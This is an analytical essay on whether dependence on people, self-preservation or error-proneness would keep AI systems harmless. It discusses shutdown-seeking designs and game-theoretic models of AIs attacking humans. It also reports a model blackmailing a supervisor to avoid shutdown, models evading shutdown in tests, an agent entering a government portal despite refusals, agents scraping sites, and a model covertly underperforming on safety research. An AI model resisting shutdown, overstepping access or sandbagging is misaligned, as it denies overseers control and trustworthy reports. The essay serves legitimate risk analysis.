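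Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep today's AI systems running, and Lee agrees. That number could fall a long way without reaching zero. Cotra asks about a world in which a thousand unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society like that a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks it would take far more than a thousand workers, probably tens of millions, because a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile, and a job that robots do 99% of still needs a person for the rest.

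The number of human workers an AI needs matters more to most people's safety than the date it becomes fully self-sufficient. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers in many countries needs something like a functioning society. As Cotra notes, one that needs only a few thousand could coerce them or find volunteers. It would then have no practical reason to keep the other eight billion people alive. Even on Lee's forecast, most people could lose the protection of being needed well before AI can do without humans altogether.

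Lee and Cotra would both watch humanoid robots to see who is right. Lee would look at their number, cost and ease of repair. Even robots with clumsy hands would worry him if they were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. If progress came mostly from specialized machines, with people carrying parts and fixing breakdowns, he would take that as a sign that humans were still essential. Cotra would count as evidence any automation that took over more of the supply chain. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, she would push back her forecast for the robot route.

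Cotra would also like someone to map the whole supply chain for AI and track how many people it needs. This would be a cheap way to monitor AI's dependence on people, and it would directly test the argument that this dependence would restrain an AI system. But it could miss a route to independence that she doesn't want to rule out, in which very capable AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such technology might take decades. A rapid spread of robots would therefore show that AI's dependence on people was ending, but that dependence could also end while robots were still spreading slowly.

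### Agents that avoid death and agents that seek it

The dependence argument also assumes that an AI would try to survive. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed that whether an idealized agent does so can depend on where its designers put zero on the reward scale. The paper studied AIXI, a mathematical model of a completely general learner that acts to maximize its reward, and a variant that already knows how its world works.

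They say that an agent dies when it receives no more observations and so takes no more actions. A dead agent collects no reward, which makes death equivalent to a state that pays zero forever. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the agent that knows its world compares

**value of staying alive = γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …**

with

**value of dying = 0**

where each *r* is the reward it expects at a future step and each γ is the weight it gives to that step. If every reward is positive, the sum is positive and the agent avoids certain death. If every reward is negative, the sum is negative and the agent takes the first action that is certain to kill it.

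Suppose an agent can run for ten steps, weights them equally and expects a reward of 0.3 at each. Its designers then subtract 1 from every reward.

| Reward scheme | Ten steps of life | Death | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per step | 3 | 0 | Stays alive |
| −0.7 per step | −7 | 0 | Dies at once |
| −0.7 per step, with death at −1 per step | −7 | −10 | Stays alive |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which actions an agent prefers, just as taking ten marks off every exam doesn't change the ranking. In the second row, the rewards for living fall while the reward for death stays at zero, so the agent stops preserving itself. In the third row, the reward for death falls as well, and the agent goes back to preserving itself.

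The theorems show that an extremely intelligent agent can still take the first chance to die. People tend to mirror-image by assuming that anything intelligent fears death, perhaps because every intelligent creature they know evolved to avoid it. The theorems don't show what any real system would do, since no computer could run AIXI, and Martin and colleagues warn that practical agents may behave differently. The sign of a language model's training rewards is not a sound basis for inferring its attitude to shutdown.

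"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" also shows that AIXI, which has to learn what its world is like, becomes more confident that the world is safe the longer it survives. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between a safe world and one in which every step carries a 10% chance of death. The chance of surviving twenty steps in the dangerous world is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so an agent that has survived them will put the chance that its world is safe at 1 / (1 + 0.12), or about 89%. If it is in fact in the dangerous world, the next step still carries a 10% chance of death, and the agent can't correct its mistake because the only thing that could prove it wrong is its own death.

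The exception is a risk the agent has never taken. An agent that has always kept away from a cliff can go on believing that jumping would kill it. This gives the dependence argument some support, because an AI that has never run without people has had no lucky escapes that could make it underestimate that risk. An AI that had got away with many smaller gambles would be more worrying.

### Building an AI that seeks its own shutdown

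If self-preservation makes an AI dangerous, its designers could try to give it the opposite goal. Martin and colleagues suggested that a suicidal agent might destroy itself as soon as it was capable enough, before it became a threat. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) developed this idea in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposing an AI whose only final goal would be to be shut down. Its developers would put obstacles in the way until it had done useful work.

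For example, developers who fear that an AI will learn to hack could lock its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code. They would offer it access to the safe in return for completing tasks. If it learned to hack, it would use the skill to open the safe. Developers worried about internet access could instead put the shutdown instructions on a website.

The proposal addresses the familiar problem that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is much easier to define and reward than something like human flourishing. Shutdown also leaves less room for excess. An AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might keep making more in case it had miscounted, but an AI that has shut down can't do anything more.

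An AI that wants to be shut down might do harm to bring that about. Suppose one AI threatens to blow up a building unless people give it money for a factory, and another makes the same threat unless people switch it off. People would probably respond to the first by switching it off, a risk it has to consider before making the threat. The same response would not deter the second, because being switched off is what it wants, and it might do some damage first to be taken seriously. People could switch it off as soon as it made the threat, but that would make it useless as a worker and would not help if it attacked without warning.

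Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a problem of designing the obstacles well, and think developers could learn from safe failures. If an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, the developers can turn it off and change the design. They could also shut it down slowly, cutting its computing power until it could do very little, so that misbehaving became a worse route to its goal than working. Or they could build shutdown-seeking AI only while testing the development process, and give other goals to the systems people use.

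These replies are reasonable when the harm is a disturbing picture, but much less reassuring when the first failure could kill people. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge in a footnote that an AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population. An AI that regarded all its copies as itself might even try to destroy the world to make sure none survived. Murder-suicide, which AI Impacts treated as an exception, would then be a known risk of a safety measure.

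Training could also produce a slightly different goal from the intended one. An AI rewarded for pressing its shutdown button might come to value pressing the button itself, and disconnect it so that pressing it no longer caused a shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which an agent learns to value steps towards shutdown and stays on to keep taking them.

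Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, has worked out a more careful version. The AI sits inside two nested containers, with a simple shutdown button between them. Developers make the outer container as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would be enough to break out of it. The AI's main goal is to shut itself down, and its second-best goal is to be helpful. Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, on four assumptions:

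- any AI with dangerous abilities would be more capable than some weaker AI that could already escape the inner container;
- developers would test such a weaker AI before building the dangerous one;
- the weaker AI would escape and press the button immediately;
- people would then stop building stronger systems.

The proof is simple, because the weaker AI would shut itself down and nobody would go on to build the dangerous one. Conitzer admits the assumptions are strong. The last assumption looks especially doubtful, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner container. Conitzer also worries about an AI that works well for so long that people can't survive without it, and then finds a way to shut itself down. That would produce something like Stock's global blackout without any hostile plan.

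An AI that neither resisted shutdown nor sought it would be safer, but such an AI is hard to build. Thornley (2024) proved in *The shutdown problem* that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. If an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, a small improvement to either can make it prefer that one.

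One remedy is to train agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments in which this worked well in small simulated worlds, but argues that it makes agents less useful. For example, an agent that could collect ten coins in a long life or one in a short life will average 5.5 if it chooses between them at random. Whether the training is worth this loss depends on how strongly AI systems would otherwise resist being shut down.

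### When an AI has little left to lose

An AI that values survival may still attack if it expects its owners to delete it anyway, much as a declining power may gamble on war. Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this problem in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under current law an AI is its owner's property, and a company will want to replace an AI whose goals overlap 40% with its own if it can have one whose goals overlap 80%. Deletion would stop the old AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Governments would back the company, so the AI has a reason to disable them too.

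In the model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other side. Even shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as a human attack. The AIs' payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

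Salib and Goldstein don't assume that killing people would doom the AIs. Suppose it would, because the AIs' hardware would soon fail, so that attacking is worth only 500 to them whatever humans do. They would much rather live in peace, which is worth 3,000. But if they expect humans to attack, holding back gets them nothing and attacking still gets them 500. Humans still do better by attacking, so the AIs should expect an attack. Fear of their own destruction therefore restrains the AIs only if they can expect to survive by holding back.

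Threatening the AIs with further punishment would not help, because they already expect the worst humans can do. In the model, each side also has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein add that an AI might still wait to plan a more effective attack, as long as it didn't lose the chance to strike first. It could not wait a hundred years, as Stock's AI does, if its owners were going to replace it soon. A secure AI can wait until it no longer needs people, but one that faces deletion may risk attacking before then.

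Promising not to delete AIs would be a fragile way to prevent conflict. In one version of the model, such a right raises the AIs' payoff for obeying humans who exploit them to 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans keep 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. They would then have less than 2,999 and would do better to leave the AIs alone, which would tempt the AIs to attack. The AIs would also have to believe the promise, even though humans who saw them growing stronger would have a reason to break it while they still could.

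Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A long series of small trades could be worth more to both sides than a fight, and courts could enforce each one. But if either side expected the other to attack, it would still do best to attack. The incentive to trade also disappears if an AI can defeat humans while losing almost nothing or has no use for their work, and owning property might help a weaker AI reach that point. Salib and Goldstein think the rights would still reduce the danger overall, because they expect conflict without those rights.

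That expectation depends heavily on the payoffs they chose. They acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, and that they picked the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another, though different companies and different AI systems may have quite different interests. The model applies only to AIs strong enough to have some chance of winning, since people can switch off weaker ones.

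Thorstad questions whether AIs would have the necessary goals. Survival may help an AI achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that continuing would be harmful, and a system that cared about harm would take that into account. Thorstad compares this to telling a dog to drop something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it but usually drops it when asked, and even when he disobeys, "he will not eat me". People have bred dogs to live with them for thousands of years, so the comparison applies to an AI only to the extent that its training has made it similarly cooperative.

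Experiments give some support to both sides. In a 2025 test by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad also discusses a study in which researchers gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A much more forceful instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%.

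Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to comply. They also stopped when told that a more capable system would replace them. This is the opposite of what Salib and Goldstein's model implies, and it suggests that much of the earlier resistance came from models trying to finish their task. But the tests were few and artificial, and stronger models have since overtaken the ones tested. None of the tested models had a realistic chance of preventing its own replacement, so their compliance is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it had one.

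## Whether an error-prone AI system is harmless

An AI system undeterred by the prospect of its own destruction might still be harmless if it makes too many mistakes. Language models contradict themselves, lose track of long tasks and can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Such a system seems unlikely to carry out a harmful plan that takes months. Most claims that an adversary is incompetent rest on impressions, but researchers have tried to measure the incompetence of AI systems.

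### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, set out the argument in a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. An AI system is misaligned if it does things its makers did not intend. A common fear is that a very intelligent system will pursue a slightly wrong goal so relentlessly that it takes over the world. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that such a system would have to be "supercoherent", sticking to one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution. People are apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they often change their minds and work against themselves. He suspected that greater intelligence generally makes behaviour less coherent.

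He tested this with the help of 14 researchers in neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, without knowing what he expected to find. Within each category, entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to be ranked lower for coherence.

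As he acknowledged, this shows only what a small group of similar people believed. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not all have meant the same thing by coherence. People may also miss the pattern in behaviour too clever for them to follow, so a crow might seem less single-minded than a sea anemone only because it is harder to understand.

Sohl-Dickstein's most important caveat was that a system can become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He suggested that effectiveness is roughly a system's total capability multiplied by the share of it that the system applies consistently. A system with 10 units of capability that applies 80% of them consistently has an effectiveness of 8. If a system has 100 units but applies only 30% of them consistently, its effectiveness is 30, almost four times as high, even though it is much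 less coherent.

He also thought that an incoherent system would be less likely to take people by surprise, because it would misbehave visibly at every stage of its development. A coherent system with slightly wrong goals might seem cooperative until the error in its goals mattered.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a group that looked for better evidence than opinions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, like the error of a kitchen scale that always reads ten grams too high. Variance is the part that changes, like the error of a scale that reads too high one minute and too low the next. The two parts add up:

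**error = bias² + variance**

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

**error-incoherence = variance / error**

The share of a model's error that comes from variance is 0 when the model makes exactly the same mistake every time and 1 when its mistakes follow no consistent direction. One would expect bias from a model that steadily pursues the wrong goal and variance from a "hot mess", a model that doesn't pursue any goal consistently.

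The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from the first half of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. They normally collected at least 30 attempts at each question or problem. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they made ten versions of each question, each preceded by a different set of worked examples, and ran each version three times. For the software problems, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed.

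### What they found

The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more erratic its errors became. This held for every task and every leading model the researchers tested. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

This is the paper's strongest result, but it doesn't quite prove that long reasoning makes models erratic. Some questions may have several wrong answers that only a long argument can make plausible. If so, the pattern would come partly from the questions rather than the models.

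When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it was among the most variable, but it shows that a single run of a shutdown experiment may reveal little about what a model will do next time.

The findings on model size were mixed:

| What the researchers compared | Error-incoherence in larger or more intelligent systems |
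|---|---|
| Qwen3 models on easy general-knowledge questions | Fell |
| Qwen3 models on the hardest ones | Stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend |
| Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 on the hardest ones | Rose for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3 |
| Small models trained to imitate an optimizer | Rose |
| Sohl-Dickstein's survey | Rose, in the opinion of those asked |

In the fourth comparison, the researchers trained models to imitate an optimizer, a program that looks for the best solution step by step, as it moved towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the models learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

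Giving models a larger budget for reasoning made their errors slightly less erratic, except with Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped much more, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. An erratic system has an advantage over a consistently wrong one, since asking it four times and comparing the answers will expose many of its mistakes. But averaging often fails when a system acts instead of answering, because an action such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

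Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. In their blog post about the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. A critic quoted an early version of the post as saying "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI." The revised list of implications unfortunately omits that sentence, which was the group's clearest response to the idea that erratic AI is safe.

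Their prediction also does not cover goals that developers train into a model by mistake. If training rewards the wrong thing, a capable model will learn to do the wrong thing consistently. The researchers believed their own tasks had no serious fault of this kind. They expect bias to dominate when training does have such a fault, and they recommend more research on these faults.

### What the ratio leaves out

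Suppose three models calculate the dose of a drug, and the correct dose is always 100 milligrams. The old model outputs 105 half the time and 115 the other half. The new model outputs 98 half the time and 104 the other half. The third is broken and always outputs 0.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 25 | 125 | 20% |
| New | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |
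| Broken | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |

The new model is better than the old one in every way that matters to a patient. Its bias and variance are both lower, and its total error has fallen by 92%. Its error-incoherence rose from 20% to 90% only because its bias fell faster than its variance. The broken model is the most dangerous of the three and has no error-incoherence.

The main objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, which a user called RobertM posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in February 2026, is that a model's high "incoherence" is no reason for reassurance. RobertM gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it does not measure how capable the model is, how often it fails or how much damage a failure would do. A superhuman system that almost never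 made a mistake could have a higher incoherence than a person.

The formula for the software problems makes this especially clear. Suppose that a model's code passes a particular test in a fraction *m* of attempts. Its bias is then 1 − *m*, and its variance is *m*(1 − *m*), so

**error-incoherence = m(1 − m) / [(1 − m)² + m(1 − m)] = m**

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If a model improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 90% of the time, its error-incoherence also rises from 10% to 90%, but this doesn't mean the model has become more erratic. Across many tests, error-incoherence can rise or fall as a model improves, because tests that the model never passes lower it. This objection doesn't apply to the finding about long attempts, because the researchers compared attempts with similar scores.

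RobertM also thought the experiment with the imitation optimizers showed nothing about models' goals. The smaller ones missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to find it, not because they had a different goal. The criticism is fair, because a consistent mistake can come from a wrong goal or from ignorance, and the formula counts both as bias.

For someone deciding whether to ignore an AI system, the number and size of its failures matter more than the mix of types. An erratic system can become more dangerous as it improves, because people use it more. Suppose an agent causes a serious accident once in every 100,000 tasks and people give it a million tasks a day. It will cause ten accidents a day. If its successor is ten times as reliable, and people therefore trust it with a hundred million tasks a day, it will cause a hundred accidents a day.

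Erratic behaviour offers some protection against harmful plans with many steps. If a plan has 20 steps and a system has a 50% chance of following it at each step, it will complete the plan about once in a million attempts. But it will complete a one-step plan half the time. The protection also depends on the system being erratic within an attempt, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured differences between attempts. An agent that picked a new goal each time and pursued it to the end would look erratic by their measure.

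One commenter on RobertM's post thought such an agent unlikely, because a system that loses track of its goal between attempts will probably also lose track of it from day to day. This seems plausible for a system that relies on memory alone, but less so for one that keeps its plan in a file. Another commenter observed that varying one's behaviour is often the best strategy. In poker, for example, a player who always bluffs with the same hands soon loses. This doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, where only one answer is right, but it does mean that an unpredictable opponent isn't necessarily confused.

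### The researchers' reply

In one of two replies under the post, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. They had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next, which they suggested calling "cross-sample error-consistency". They had not studied how many errors models make, or whether the errors within one attempt fit together. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence.

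They then changed "incoherence" in the original summary to "error incoherence" in the version for the 2026 ICLR conference. The blog post now describes the link between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later post on the same forum, concludes that people had argued past each other mostly because they used one word to mean different things. That is true of much of the dispute, but the disagreement about what to expect from more capable systems is real.

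The researchers did not change their position on that question. In the longer reply, one of them wrote that having RobertM's hypothetical model, whose errors are tiny and nearly all erratic, would be "a much better position to be in". If it pursued a goal it hadn't been trained to pursue, the goal would at least not be the same in every copy and at every moment. The researcher added that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but do little to change the mix of bias and variance in what remains. The researcher also pointed out that trends measured in small models have often continued in much larger ones, and trusted such trends more than thought experiments.

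When mistakes are the same size, a random one is usually better than one that all copies of a model share, because people can catch it by checking one copy against another. But models with the same error-incoherence can differ enormously in how much harm they do.

RobertM also complained that the paper more or less assumed away deliberate deception. The researcher replied that a deceptive model would count as biased, because it would consistently produce an outcome people did not want. That is correct if the tests catch it doing so. A model that behaved well whenever it was tested would show no such bias, and its few remaining errors could be as erratic as any other model's.

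### The Australian Medicare breach

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had set the agent to look into public spending on medicines. It tried different techniques to get the information and opened both public and non-public files on the portal.

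The direct harm was small. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems, but it found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to July 18 and quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who said the information was not particularly sensitive and had since been made public. He compared the agent to someone climbing a fence that was not very high, but he was worried that it had done so without being asked.

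Some security researchers doubt that the OpenAI agent bypassed any barrier. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that old copies of the site's code pointed the statistics service to an address that required no password, so the agent may have gone where the site directed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said that the agent found a way around repeated refusals. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs when the article appeared, so outsiders could not tell which account was right.

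Either way, nobody involved wanted to break into a government system. Cipolla warned that people underestimate those who do damage without gaining from it, and an agent researching drug prices is easy to underestimate. The harm stayed small because of what the agent reached. If the same agent had reached patients' records or a hospital's controls during the same harmless assignment, the result could have been much worse. In the rule for responding, *L* depends on what a system can reach as well as on what it is trying to do.

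The breach doesn't prove the hot mess theory, because error-incoherence is measured over many attempts at the same task and can't be calculated from a single incident. The government's account also describes a system that persisted in an ordinary assignment, which is close to the opposite of getting distracted by French poetry. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) describes an investigation by the security firm Asymmetric, which found that OpenAI agents had taken data from 55 websites between March and September. Most of the data was public, but the agents had also tried to find exposed configuration files and create accounts. Similar conduct on so many sites suggests that the breach was part of a pattern rather than a random lapse.

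The breach is also evidence that misbehaviour can be hard to notice even without a hidden plan. OpenAI did not discover it until August, while reviewing its models' activity, and told the government on September 10 in an email to a general mailbox. Australia's security agencies had not noticed anything. Ax Sharma, a security researcher whom Coker quotes, reasonably concluded that other organizations should not expect to spot such behaviour without dedicated monitoring.

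### How long the weakness will last

An AI system too unreliable to do serious harm today may not stay that way. METR, the AI testing organization, measures reliability with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models had reached as much as 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

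A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If a dangerous project would take an expert 200 hours, a 27-hour horizon would reach that length after just under three doublings, or ten to eleven months. The trend may slow, and harmful projects may be unlike METR's tasks. But anyone who dismissed a system because of this gap would need to reassess it well within a year.

Modest reductions in the rate of error can transform what a system is able to do. As a simplification, assume that a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. With a horizon of *H* hours, its chance of completing a task of *T* hours is then

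**chance of completion = 0.5^(T/H)**

A model with a one-hour horizon has a 0.5^10 chance of completing a ten-hour task, or about one in a thousand, while a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 0.5^(10/27) chance, or about 77%. Someone who had watched the first model fail a few hundred times could easily have concluded that such tasks were beyond AI. Although those failures would have been good evidence about that model, they would have been poor evidence about its successors, just as an adversary's failures with one weapon are poor evidence about its chances with another.

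This also dates the results of Hägele and colleagues. The models they tested came out when the best time horizons were around an hour or two, so many of the tasks on which those models made erratic errors are short by present standards. If errors still become more erratic on long tasks, they now do so much later, after a system has had time to do far more.

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting how fast AI would stop failing. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, about future risks and technologies. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared their answers with events and found that both groups had underestimated progress on AI tests. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International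 Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the AI specialists 8.6%.

These were only a few questions, and they all concerned the same wave of progress, so the errors were not independent. People have also overestimated how quickly machines would advance in the physical world, as the slow spread of delivery robots and self-driving cars shows. The record weakens the case for relying on experts' confidence that an ability is many years away, particularly where a computer can check the answers, but it does not justify believing every bold prediction.

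### Whether the weakness is real

A recent AI model, unlike a calculator, may be capable of better work than it produces, though people tend to read a bad result as showing what a system could do. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. The model did less well on coding tasks when OpenAI presented them as safety research than on similar tasks presented as work on making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this.

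OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, though it did not find the exact cause. It thought the model would have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly. The evidence does not show that the model was hiding dangerous abilities as part of a plan. Still, anyone who had seen only the poor work could reasonably have blamed incompetence.

This makes the argument from incompetence weaker for AI than for most other adversaries. Aum Shinrikyo's members were certainly trying to do harm when they sprayed Tokyo with bacteria that proved harmless, so their failure was evidence of what they couldn't do. A model's failure is evidence of inability only if the model was trying, and the researchers who compared its work on matched tasks learned more than its score on either kind alone could have shown. Deliberate underperformance might also look erratic if it happened on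 only some attempts, so error-incoherence can't distinguish a model that is unable to do something reliably from one that is sometimes unwilling.

AI companies' own judgements about what their models can't yet do may also rest on weak evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk from AI that automates research and development to be very low, based partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. The risk may still have been very low, but an inadequately supported assurance gives outsiders little reason to stop monitoring it.

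### Test scores and real work

Sceptics reply that tests exaggerate what AI can do. Test tasks come with clear instructions, everything needed to complete them and a checkable answer, whereas real work often involves vague requests, missing information and colleagues who change their minds. A system that does well on tests may therefore be nearly useless at real work, and a harmful project would presumably be at least as messy as an honest one.

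OpenAI published some good evidence for this in November 2026. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated how often the company's agents completed, without help, the research tasks that its staff gave them. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's best result was a 50% success rate on tasks of up to 27 hours. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the agents could handle real research tasks only about a tenth as long as those they could handle in METR's tests. Their success also varied widely by type of work. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that makes models available to users.

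The comparison is rough, because researchers probably give their agents different tasks from the ones in METR's tests. But a large gap is believable, and it should make people cautious about claims that AI can already do a skilled person's job.

An AI system's errors today are much weaker evidence that AI will stay harmless than that it is harmless now, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March and doubled in seven months. If tests overstate the real time horizon tenfold, and both horizons double every 3.6 months, real ability would lag behind the test results by about a year. That year would help anyone preparing a defence, but it does not justify ignoring the problem.

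The sceptics' reply also applies only to harm that takes skill. An agent that is less competent than its test scores suggest is less likely to complete a long and difficult attack, but more likely to cause an accident, especially if those scores led people to give it access to important systems. If the sceptics are right, companies that rely on test results are putting agents in charge of work they will often get wrong. That would be a good reason to worry less about an AI takeover in the near future and more about what an ordinary agent can delete, publish or break into while trying to do its job.
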